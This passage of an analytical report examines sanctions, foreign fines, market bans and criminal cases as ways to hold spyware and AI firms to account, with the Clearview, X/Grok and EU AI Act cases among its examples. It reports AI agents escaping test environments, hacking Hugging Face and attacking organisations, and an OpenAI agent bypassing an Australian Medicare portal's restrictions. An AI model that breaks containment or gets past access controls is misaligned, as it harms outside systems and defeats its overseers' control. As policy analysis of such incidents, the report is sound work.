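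Spyware firms also change their names and open companies abroad, which makes sanctions easier to evade. Candiru, now Saito Tech, changed its name four times between 2016 and 2020, before the United States listed it, and the Commerce Department listed the earlier names as well. The Atlantic Council found that about 14% of vendors had changed their names, some of them after bad publicity. Vendors set up foreign companies to be closer to customers. Quadream, an Israeli firm founded partly by former NSO employees, said in court papers that it had set up its Cypriot partner solely to sell in the EU. Graham and colleagues found that these practices changed little through 2024, so sanctions do not seem to have caused them.

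There is some evidence that stricter rules led some people to relocate. Around the start of 2025, Haaretz and TechCrunch reported that Israeli specialists in breaking into phones were setting up companies in Barcelona. Israel's tighter export rules were one reason, but the reports also mentioned the weather and the cost of living.

Another difficulty is that no government has regularly sanctioned the companies that resell spyware. Graham and colleagues identified ten such companies in Mexico, some of which sold it under contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name.

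The people who run these firms can also leave them. The founders in the Atlantic Council's first study had been involved in an average of 2.2 companies each, and the study recommended that governments look at individuals as well as firms. Hulio, for example, ran NSO when it was listed. The listing ruined NSO's shareholders, but after leaving he co-founded Dream, a cybersecurity company that investors valued at $1.1 billion in 2025. He now urges governments to run AI models on their own equipment so that no foreign supplier can cut them off, according to HotNews.ro's *De la spart telefoane, la păzit secrete de stat*.

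### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

NSO took in about $240 million in 2020. The hypothetical AI developer in the earlier examples, with a turnover of $40 billion, would take in that much in a little over two days. A blacklisting that pushed NSO to the edge of default might be only a nuisance to a company of that size. But NSO was vulnerable because it depended on outside finance, and so do many AI developers, which keep raising money to pay for computing power. Israel depends on American weapons, which may help explain why it tightened its export rules so quickly. The United States and China would have less reason to do what a foreign government wanted.

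Governments that buy spyware in secret may not care that the seller is sanctioned, and they have few other suppliers. AI developers sell mostly to businesses, whose banks and lawyers would press them to drop a sanctioned supplier. An asset freeze could therefore cost an AI developer a larger share of its sales than it cost Intellexa.

The biggest difference between NSO and AI developers is intent. NSO's main product breaks into phones, so the company could be certain of avoiding punishment only by giving that product up. To make it do so, a penalty would have to outweigh the profits of the whole business. An AI developer that wants to prevent an accidental crossing has to pay only for better containment and perhaps accept a later release. NSO's persistence is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would ignore similar penalties. A threat too small to close a spyware firm might still persuade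 a developer to spend $50 million on precautions.

Spyware makers were also easier to punish because outsiders could find the evidence. Pegasus and Predator leave traces on the phones they infect. Apple warns customers whose phones have been attacked, and researchers at the Citizen Lab and Amnesty International can examine the phones without the spyware maker's help. If an AI model copies itself to an outside server, however, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

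## Fines and market bans imposed from abroad

A state that cannot cut off a foreign developer's chips may still have customers the developer wants. The state can fine the developer for what its models do, and ban it from the market if it refuses to comply. Neither measure needs the home state's consent, but both raise the question of how far a state's law applies outside its territory.

### Making rules and enforcing them

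International law separates a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. In the classic case, from 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer of the watch. France objected that only a French court could try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its own law to acts abroad. Turkey could apply its law because the collision had its effects on a Turkish ship, and could enforce it because the officer had come into a Turkish port.

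States later reversed the specific result by treaty, and many lawyers reject the court's assumption that international law allows whatever it doesn't forbid. But the idea that a state may regulate foreign conduct with effects on its territory survived, mainly in competition law. In 1945, in a case against the aluminium company Alcoa, a US appeals court applied American law to an agreement that foreign producers had made abroad, because they intended it to affect US imports and it did. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of this idea for effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

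An agent that breaks into a health service's website affects the country that runs the service, but a model that resists being switched off in a Californian data centre may have no effects in any other country. The effects doctrine therefore gives other states little basis for punishing some of the behaviour that campaigners most want to forbid. A state can get around this by requiring anyone who wants to sell a model there to show that they control it, wherever they keep it.

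Enforcement is harder against a developer based abroad. EU inspectors cannot search an office in San Francisco without American permission, and most American states' laws on recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines. A government that fines a foreign developer can therefore collect only what it can seize within its own borders, plus whatever the developer will pay to keep doing business there.

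### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate foreign AI developers. Under Article 2, it covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and, with some exceptions, research and testing before a product reaches the market.

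Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the practices that Article 5 bans. These include social scoring and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

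The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Article 101 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine these developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, but it does not ban a model from copying itself or escaping from a test. Campaigners want to forbid these behaviours, which EU law instead places under the duty to manage risk.

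The Commission can impose the 3% fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which makes Article 101 a negligence rule. In the earlier example, a 3% fine was just large enough under such a rule, but if a careless developer's chance of punishment after a crossing falls from 50% to below about 42%, the precaution costs the developer more than it saves.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these powers began on 2 August 2026.

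### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began with requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, dates the first of these to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

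In October the European Commission's AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. By 24 November it had sent each company two requests and received the replies, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

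Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. None of these steps had led to a fine by early December.

If the proceedings go ahead, the companies will probably argue that the Act exempts testing. A Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face (quoted in Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This reading resembles the effects doctrine and goes further than Article 2, which depends on a product being on sale or its output being used in the EU. The Commission could also cite Article 55,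 which requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale or use, but a court might hold that this duty covers only models already on the market.

The Commission has also acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, which is also the subject of a criminal case in Paris. On 2 December it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that undress people in photographs. The Commission can more easily fine an app store with offices and revenue in Europe than the anonymous maker of such an app.

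The Commission may hesitate to go further because the US government has threatened to retaliate against European technology rules. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected more than 60 billion photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that finds a person's other pictures from a single image. A New York Times investigation made the company widely known in January 2020. In May 2021 privacy groups complained to regulators in five European countries, and all five found Clearview's practices unlawful. The Dutch regulator later opened its own investigation.

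The regulators relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or on the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there. The AI Act bans indiscriminate scraping of facial images, which is almost exactly Clearview's business, but the ban may not apply to a company with no European customers.

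| Country | Year | Penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision | Unpaid |
| Austria | 2023 | No fine, but a finding that Clearview acted illegally | Criminal complaint in 2025 |
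| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continued violations | Unpaid |

Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia. Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver the Greek decision, but nobody from Clearview came to collect it. Italy had the same problem and asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect to be paid.

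Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said the company cannot delete only French people's data because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French.

In the United Kingdom, unlike elsewhere, Clearview went to court. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the law does not cover. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this, holding that the Commissioner could fine the company. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 but does not appear to have ruled yet.

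The Court of Appeal must decide whether Clearview AI itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing is related to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments takes it outside the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Privacy International, a campaign group taking part in the case, argues that only governments can claim that last protection. Clearview says that an order to delete British people's data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If it cannot tell whose faces it holds, it might have to delete the whole database.

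Canadian courts have also taken a broad view of their jurisdiction. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the province's order against Clearview, although the company had stopped doing business there. According to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026), collecting residents' data from the internet is likely to create enough of a connection for local law to apply. However, having jurisdiction does not ensure that a Canadian regulator can collect a fine in New York.

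### Directors and customers

The Dutch regulator began looking for someone it could punish more easily when it announced its fine in September 2024. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. NL Times quoted him as saying that directors are liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, have the power to stop it and do nothing. The regulator confirmed the inquiry to Solomon in 2025 but does not appear to have announced a result.

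Wolfsen's test would cover an AI executive who kept an agent running after engineers had warned that its containment was failing. It would be hard to apply to an executive who had never heard about the problem, so it may give executives another reason not to ask about problems. A fine on a director is also no easier to collect abroad than a fine on a company, unless the director owns something in Europe or goes there.

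A criminal case could restrict a director's travel. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb asked prosecutors in Austria to act against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data with up to a year in prison. Prosecutors could seek an arrest warrant valid across the EU, which would make travel to Europe risky for the managers. The prosecutors have announced no charges so far. The Austrian offence requires intent to profit unlawfully or harm someone, so it would rarely apply to a red line crossed by accident.

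European governments have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden fined its own police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they risk heavy penalties for using it. Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU, so the rules have probably cost it some sales, but they have not stopped it from collecting images of Europeans' faces.

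Private plaintiffs in the United States got more out of Clearview than European regulators did. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of claims under an Illinois privacy law. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the plaintiffs took a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $225 million. The European fines came to about €96 million without the British one, which would have been a severe penalty if regulators could have collected it.

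### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, found it easier to influence OpenAI than Clearview. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The company restored the service four weeks later after telling users more about how it used their data, letting them object to the use of that data in training and asking their age.

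OpenAI probably gave in to Italy's order because regulators in other European countries were starting to ask the same questions, which put the whole EU market at risk. It did not need the Italian market itself. It later said that its Italian revenue in the period had been about a twentieth of a €15 million fine, or less than €1 million. The order also told OpenAI what to change and ended once it had done so, which made complying a better option than leaving.

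In December 2024, Italy's privacy watchdog, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI and did not find the company innocent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

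Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when Italy's regulator, the Garante, began its case, but opened one in Dublin during the investigation. Every national regulator can fine a company that has no EU office, but they may be unable to collect. A company with an EU office has assets there, but it can to some extent choose its regulator by choosing where to open the office. The AI Act prevents this choice for general-purpose models by making the Commission responsible for enforcement.

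On 30 January 2025 the Garante also ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores at about the same time. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so losing Italian users cost it almost nothing in sales. The Garante could make its order effective only with help from companies that need the Italian market.

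### Developers that need the market

A company will not pay more to stay in a market than the market is worth to it. This limits the fines a foreign state can enforce, as does the value of the assets it can seize. If the hypothetical developer made a quarter of its sales in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $2 billion in profit, so it would rather pay a fine of $1.2 billion. If it made only 5% of its sales there, it would earn $400 million a year and would pay only if it expected at least three more years of business. Clearview had no European sales, so it had no reason to pay anything.

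A ban from the EU market can threaten a company more than a fine if it has many customers there, but it matters little to a company with few. Like an asset freeze, a ban also disrupts those customers' businesses. Italy managed without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, when few businesses depended on it, but a similar ban would be much harder to sustain now.

Even companies with large European businesses can delay a penalty for years. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice did not settle the matter until 2024. A delayed fine still affects a company's decisions if its managers expect to pay it eventually, but a fast-growing AI developer might accept a large penalty seven years away in return for an earlier release.

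### Open weights

A market ban has even less effect once a developer has published a model's weights. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order, under a licence that let anyone use and sell it. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers by the end of that month. Blocking DeepSeek's app kept Italians' conversations off the company's servers, which was the Garante's concern, but anyone in Italy with a suitable computer could still run the model. The order would have done very little if the concern had been that R1 could escape or attack other systems.

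The Commission would face the same difficulty if it asked a developer to recall a published model. The developer could delete its own copy and ask hosting platforms to do the same, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The AI Act exempts openly published models from some of its duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, so the Commission could still fine the developer of a dangerous one. Whether it could collect the fine would again depend on the developer's business in Europe.

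A state can still regulate the companies that use the weights. It can forbid its banks, hospitals and cloud providers from running a particular model, much as the Dutch regulator warned organisations not to use Clearview. Most businesses would obey, but criminals and some hobbyists would not. The ban also costs the developer little if it earned nothing from those users.

Threats of fines or market bans have to deter developers of open models before they publish the weights. A developer that sells cloud services or a paid version in Europe can lose that income, so it has a reason to test a model before publishing it. A developer that gives its models away and earns its money at home does not have this reason.

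## Criminal cases against foreign AI companies and executives

A developer with no sales or property abroad has little to fear from a foreign fine, but foreign prosecutors may still have leverage over executives who want to travel. In 2026 French prosecutors pursued Elon Musk and his companies over the chatbot Grok. Australia's government asked whether OpenAI had committed a crime when one of its agents broke into a government website. The French case has gone much further, probably because it concerns choices people made.

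### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

The investigation began after the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports on 12 January 2025, one from a member of parliament, alleging that Musk's social network X used biased algorithms. The prosecutor brought in the police in July, and Musk called the case politically motivated. In November prosecutors added suspected complicity in distributing sexual images of children, and Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France. In January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) that Grok had generated (Emirates 24/7, *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*, 2026).

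On 3 February French police searched X's Paris office, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews on 20 April. In her press release, printed in English in BetaNews' *French authorities summon Elon Musk after raiding X offices* (2026), she listed seven suspected offences and said the ultimate goal was to make X comply with French law. The interviews were voluntary. Anyone who attends one may leave or stay silent, and the investigation can continue without them.

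Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended their interviews in the French investigation. The US Justice Department declined to help the French, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*. The refusal probably hurts the investigation more than the missed interviews, because most of the people and records that could show who decided what are in the United States.

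On 7 May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. She asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation. Under French law, judges can do this when they have serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence. This step comes before any decision to hold a trial, and the case may end without one. The Straits Times' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* explains that if the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

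The judges do not appear to have taken this step by early December. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, called for it in August in a forthcoming book about her work. When a prosecutor campaigns for a decision that judges have yet to make, the suspects' lawyers can argue that the case is personal.

Users asked Grok for the images, and prosecutors mainly suspect X and its managers of complicity, which in French law means knowingly helping someone else to commit an offence. The prosecutors therefore do not have to prove anything about Grok's state of mind. They say that X replaced its tool for detecting child abuse images with an in-house system in 2025, and that its reports of such images connected with France fell by 81.4% between June and October. Experts consulted by the prosecutors thought that safeguards could have prevented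 Grok from producing the images.

A drop in reports doesn't show that anyone wanted the images to spread. Prosecutors would have to show that managers knew what their decisions were causing and carried on. Their case is probably strongest for the months after January 2026, when the deepfakes were in the news and X's managers almost certainly knew about them. In mid-April Grok could reportedly still produce such images, although the company had promised stronger safeguards.

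### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an agent that researched public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When it could not get some of the data, it bypassed restrictions on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign of access to patient records. Ministers called the impact minor.

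OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, in a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox for reports of security flaws. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister tabled in parliament, staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days.

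Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether someone had committed an offence, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI apologised five days later and promised its own task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Senate called for the AI companies' chief executives to appear, but it cannot force witnesses to come from abroad. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry into AI.

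Nobody has been charged. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That is an odd reason, since the government was itself the victim and had known the main facts for weeks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked him on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company would not face criminal penalties. The government has kept the findings of its review secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it thought the law had a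 gap or thought the breach was too minor to prosecute.

### A hacking offence without a hacker

Even a determined prosecutor would have struggled to win a conviction under Australia's Criminal Code, which punishes unauthorised access to restricted data with up to two years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused the access, meant to cause it and knew that it was unauthorised. Causation is easier to prove than intent or knowledge, because a substantial contribution is enough, and people at OpenAI started the agent and gave it access to the internet. The Code also covers acts abroad that have results in Australia.

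Like most crimes, the offence requires a guilty state of mind (mens rea), in this case intent and knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have either, the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). The prosecutor therefore has to prove that the company or a person who works there had them. OpenAI's staff wanted statistics, and on the published facts, none of them chose to break into the portal and none knew about the break-in until August.

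The Code also treats a person as intending a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Dana McKay of RMIT University called it "a bit disingenuous" to describe the agent as misaligned, because developers program their models to overcome obstacles. If OpenAI had known that an agent without safeguards would break through any refusal it met, a prosecutor could argue that the company intended the break-in. Knowing only that the agent might do so would not be enough.

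Albanese said that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), by the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis, argues that the law should, in some circumstances, treat a company's algorithms as part of the company's own mind. A court that accepted this could hold that OpenAI knew the access was unauthorised because its agent had received a refusal. The conviction would then rest on knowledge that no human at the company had at the time, which in practice is close to strict liability.

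### Borrowing a manager's mind, or a company's culture

Companies don't have minds either, so courts have usually attributed a person's state of mind to them. English courts looked for a "directing mind", someone senior enough to count as the company itself. In 1971 the House of Lords decided that a Tesco shop manager was too junior, so his failure to notice a misleading price for washing powder was not the company's failure. Britain relaxed the rule in 2023 by making companies liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers, and in 2025 its government introduced a bill to extend this to all crimes. All these rules, like the broader American one, require a human offender, and there was none in the Medicare case.

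Australia's Code goes further and lets a prosecutor establish a company's intent, knowledge or recklessness by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach of the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The culture of a single part of the company is enough, so a research team's habits would count. In the Medicare case, the prosecutor could argue that the team let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet, and that nobody noticed the result for almost eight weeks.

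Such a team has plainly been careless, but careless supervision isn't the same as a culture that tolerates hacking. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI, calls the company's cybersecurity woeful and says it could easily have stopped the breach. If he is right, OpenAI was negligent. Under the Code, a court can find a company negligent based on its conduct as a whole, including poor supervision, but negligence isn't enough for the access offence. Australian prosecutors have also rarely used the culture provisions, so they would be testing them more or less for the first time, against one of the world's richest companies.

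Recklessness might be a better standard for AI developers, because nobody at a laboratory wants an agent to escape, but many people there know that it could. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. At present, recklessness isn't enough for the access offence. For a more serious offence, altering data in a way that impairs a computer, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the offender must still know that the alteration is unauthorised.

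If parliament rewrote the access offence to require only recklessness, the outcome of a prosecution could depend on the date of the breach. The Medicare incident may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In June, OpenAI could have said that it had no reason to expect such a breach. It would find that hard to say about a breach in December, after the attack on Hugging Face and the six further incidents that it disclosed in September. So a recklessness offence would treat the first accident of a kind more leniently than later ones. It would also give developers a reason not to look for risks, because a company can be reckless only about risks that its people know of.

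### Failing to prevent harm

The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One asks officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

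The best-known offence of this type is in Britain's Bribery Act of 2010. A company that does business in Britain is guilty if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, even if no manager knew. It can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Rolls-Royce paid £497 million in 2017 to settle a British case that included this offence. Australia adopted a similar offence for bribes to foreign officials in 2024.

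Under these laws, the company is guilty only if a person has committed bribery. An AI agent can't commit a crime, so a law about AI would have to describe the harmful conduct itself, and could take that description from an agreed list of red lines. Parliament would also have to decide whether the company or the prosecution must prove its case about the company's precautions. In the bribery laws, the company has to show that its procedures were adequate. The wording of the Australian recommendation suggests that the prosecution would have to show that the developer's steps were not reasonable, and most of the evidence for that would be on OpenAI's servers.

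A failure-to-prevent offence is a negligence rule, and Australia plans to write some of the expected precautions into law. It is considering requiring developers to maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties, and the government wants to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The standards would apply to developers of advanced AI that want to operate in Australia, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI*. If the new offence had the same limit, it would not cover a foreign laboratory that did no business in Australia, even if the laboratory's AI agent hacked an Australian hospital.

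Strict liability would remove the question of whether the developer took reasonable steps, leaving it only the defence of an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts. Australia's official guide to drafting offences generally reserves strict liability for minor offences, which are punishable by fines of up to about A$100,000 for companies and carry no prison sentence. Such a fine would be negligible for OpenAI. Parliament could set a much higher one, but companies could then be convicted of a serious crime without proof that they were at fault.

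None of this necessarily applies to executives. The Australian proposal for a failure-to-prevent offence mentions only companies. Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable too, because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". American food law has a rule of that sort. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem or correct it promptly. The prosecution did not have to prove intent. He was fined only $250, which made the rule easier to accept. Imprisoning the chief executive of an AI laboratory on the same basis would be much harder to defend.

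### Fairness, overdeterrence and silence

People usually take a criminal conviction to mean that the defendant deserves blame. A developer that has an accident after taking every precaution its peers thought sensible does not obviously deserve blame. The failure-to-prevent offence answers this objection if developers can find out in advance what steps count as reasonable. Until the Australian standards exist, developers can only guess what those steps are, and a jury would judge their guesses after an accident, when the risk looks obvious.

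The law can also deter too much. Suppose a break-in like the one in June does $10 million of harm, mostly the cost of investigating it. The $50 million precaution from the earlier example lowers the yearly chance of a crossing by six percentage points, so it would prevent only $600,000 of harm a year on average. A penalty large enough to make developers take that precaution would waste money. But if one crossing in a hundred were a disaster that cost $100 billion, the same precaution would prevent another $60 million of harm a year on average and would be worth buying.

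The case for heavy penalties on small crossings therefore depends on small crossings having the same causes as disasters. Albanese hinted at this link when he called the incident minor but warned of "more serious implications" in other areas. The conservative opposition welcomed the plans, but its cybersecurity spokesman, Aaron Violi, wants safeguards that don't stifle innovation, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

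The threat of prosecution may also discourage companies from telling Australia about breaches. Australia's own systems didn't detect this one, and it knows about the incident because OpenAI wrote to it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that reporting such breaches was currently voluntary, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. Another of the 18 recommendations asks the government to explore protection for developers that disclose incidents, similar to the "limited use" rules that already restrict what agencies may do with companies' reports of cyberattacks. Those rules were never meant to give immunity from prosecution, so a developer could still think it safer not to report.

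### When the executive stays at home

If a prosecutor overcomes all this and charges an American executive who stays in California, the simplest next step is an arrest warrant. If French judges issued one for Musk, they could extend it to the whole EU through a European arrest warrant, which other member states must normally carry out. For 32 kinds of serious offence, including computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children, their courts don't check whether the act is also a crime in their own country. Musk would then risk arrest when he visited Tesla's factory near Berlin.

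Outside the EU, France could ask Interpol to circulate a red notice, a request that police forces find a person and hold them until an extradition request arrives. Each country decides how to respond. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political matters, so Musk's complaint that the case is politically motivated could also serve as a legal argument against a notice.

Some countries can try defendants in their absence. In France, a person convicted this way can usually demand a new trial if they later appear. In 2010 a court in Milan convicted three Google executives in their absence and gave them suspended six-month sentences because users had uploaded a video to Google Video that showed teenagers bullying a disabled boy. Google said that none of the three had seen or reviewed it, and an appeal court acquitted them in 2012. The case shows the risk of prosecuting managers for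 something that a service did without their knowledge. Australian courts generally require a person accused of a serious crime to be present when the trial starts, so prosecutors there would first have to bring the executive to court.

Prosecutors could ask the United States for extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect to another country. Extradition treaties normally require dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. The treaty between Australia and the United States also requires that both countries make it punishable by more than a year in prison. In the Paris case, complicity in distributing child abuse images would probably meet the dual criminality requirement, while Holocaust denial would not, because the American constitution protects it as speech.

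A failure-to-prevent offence would probably fail the dual criminality test for extradition. American federal hacking law punishes intentional access to computers, and the new laws on advanced AI in California and New York rely on civil penalties, so an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to contain an AI agent would usually have committed no American crime. This obstacle would disappear if states, including the executive's home state, wrote the same red lines into their criminal codes, with similar rules on fault and prison sentences long enough to qualify for extradition.

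Even when dual criminality is met, the US secretary of state has the final say on extradition. The treaty with France does not oblige either country to surrender its own citizens. The US government refused to help with evidence in the X case, so it is very unlikely to extradite Musk.

### The arrest of Pavel Durov

Executives who are safe at home may still be arrested when they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram and runs it from Dubai, when he landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Brousse's cybercrime section had opened the investigation that led to his arrest. Four days after the arrest, judges placed him under formal investigation over crimes that people had committed on Telegram and over the company's alleged refusal to give investigators information. They released him on bail of €5 million, ordered him to report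 to the police twice a week and barred him from leaving France. They let him go to Dubai for a few weeks in March 2025 and lifted the travel ban that November. The case does not appear to have come to trial.

In September 2024, within a month of his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Telegram reported meeting 14 requests from the United States in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the whole year. Durov played down the change and said that Telegram had already been able to disclose such data in most countries. The timing and size of the increase make it likely that the arrest was a major cause.

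The arrest worked before any court had decided whether Durov was guilty. Arresting executives is attractive because it can work without a conviction, but that is also the main reason to worry about it. A prosecutor with a weak case can impose heavy burdens on a person for more than a year, and a government that wants concessions from a foreign company may find that useful.

Durov was an unusually good target. He owns Telegram and could change its policy himself, he is a French citizen as well as a Russian and Emirati one, and no powerful government was determined to protect him. A hired chief executive of an AI laboratory answers to shareholders and a board, and the company can replace that person or send someone else to Europe. China's reaction to Canada's arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou in 2018 showed how risky it can be to detain someone whom a major power wants back.

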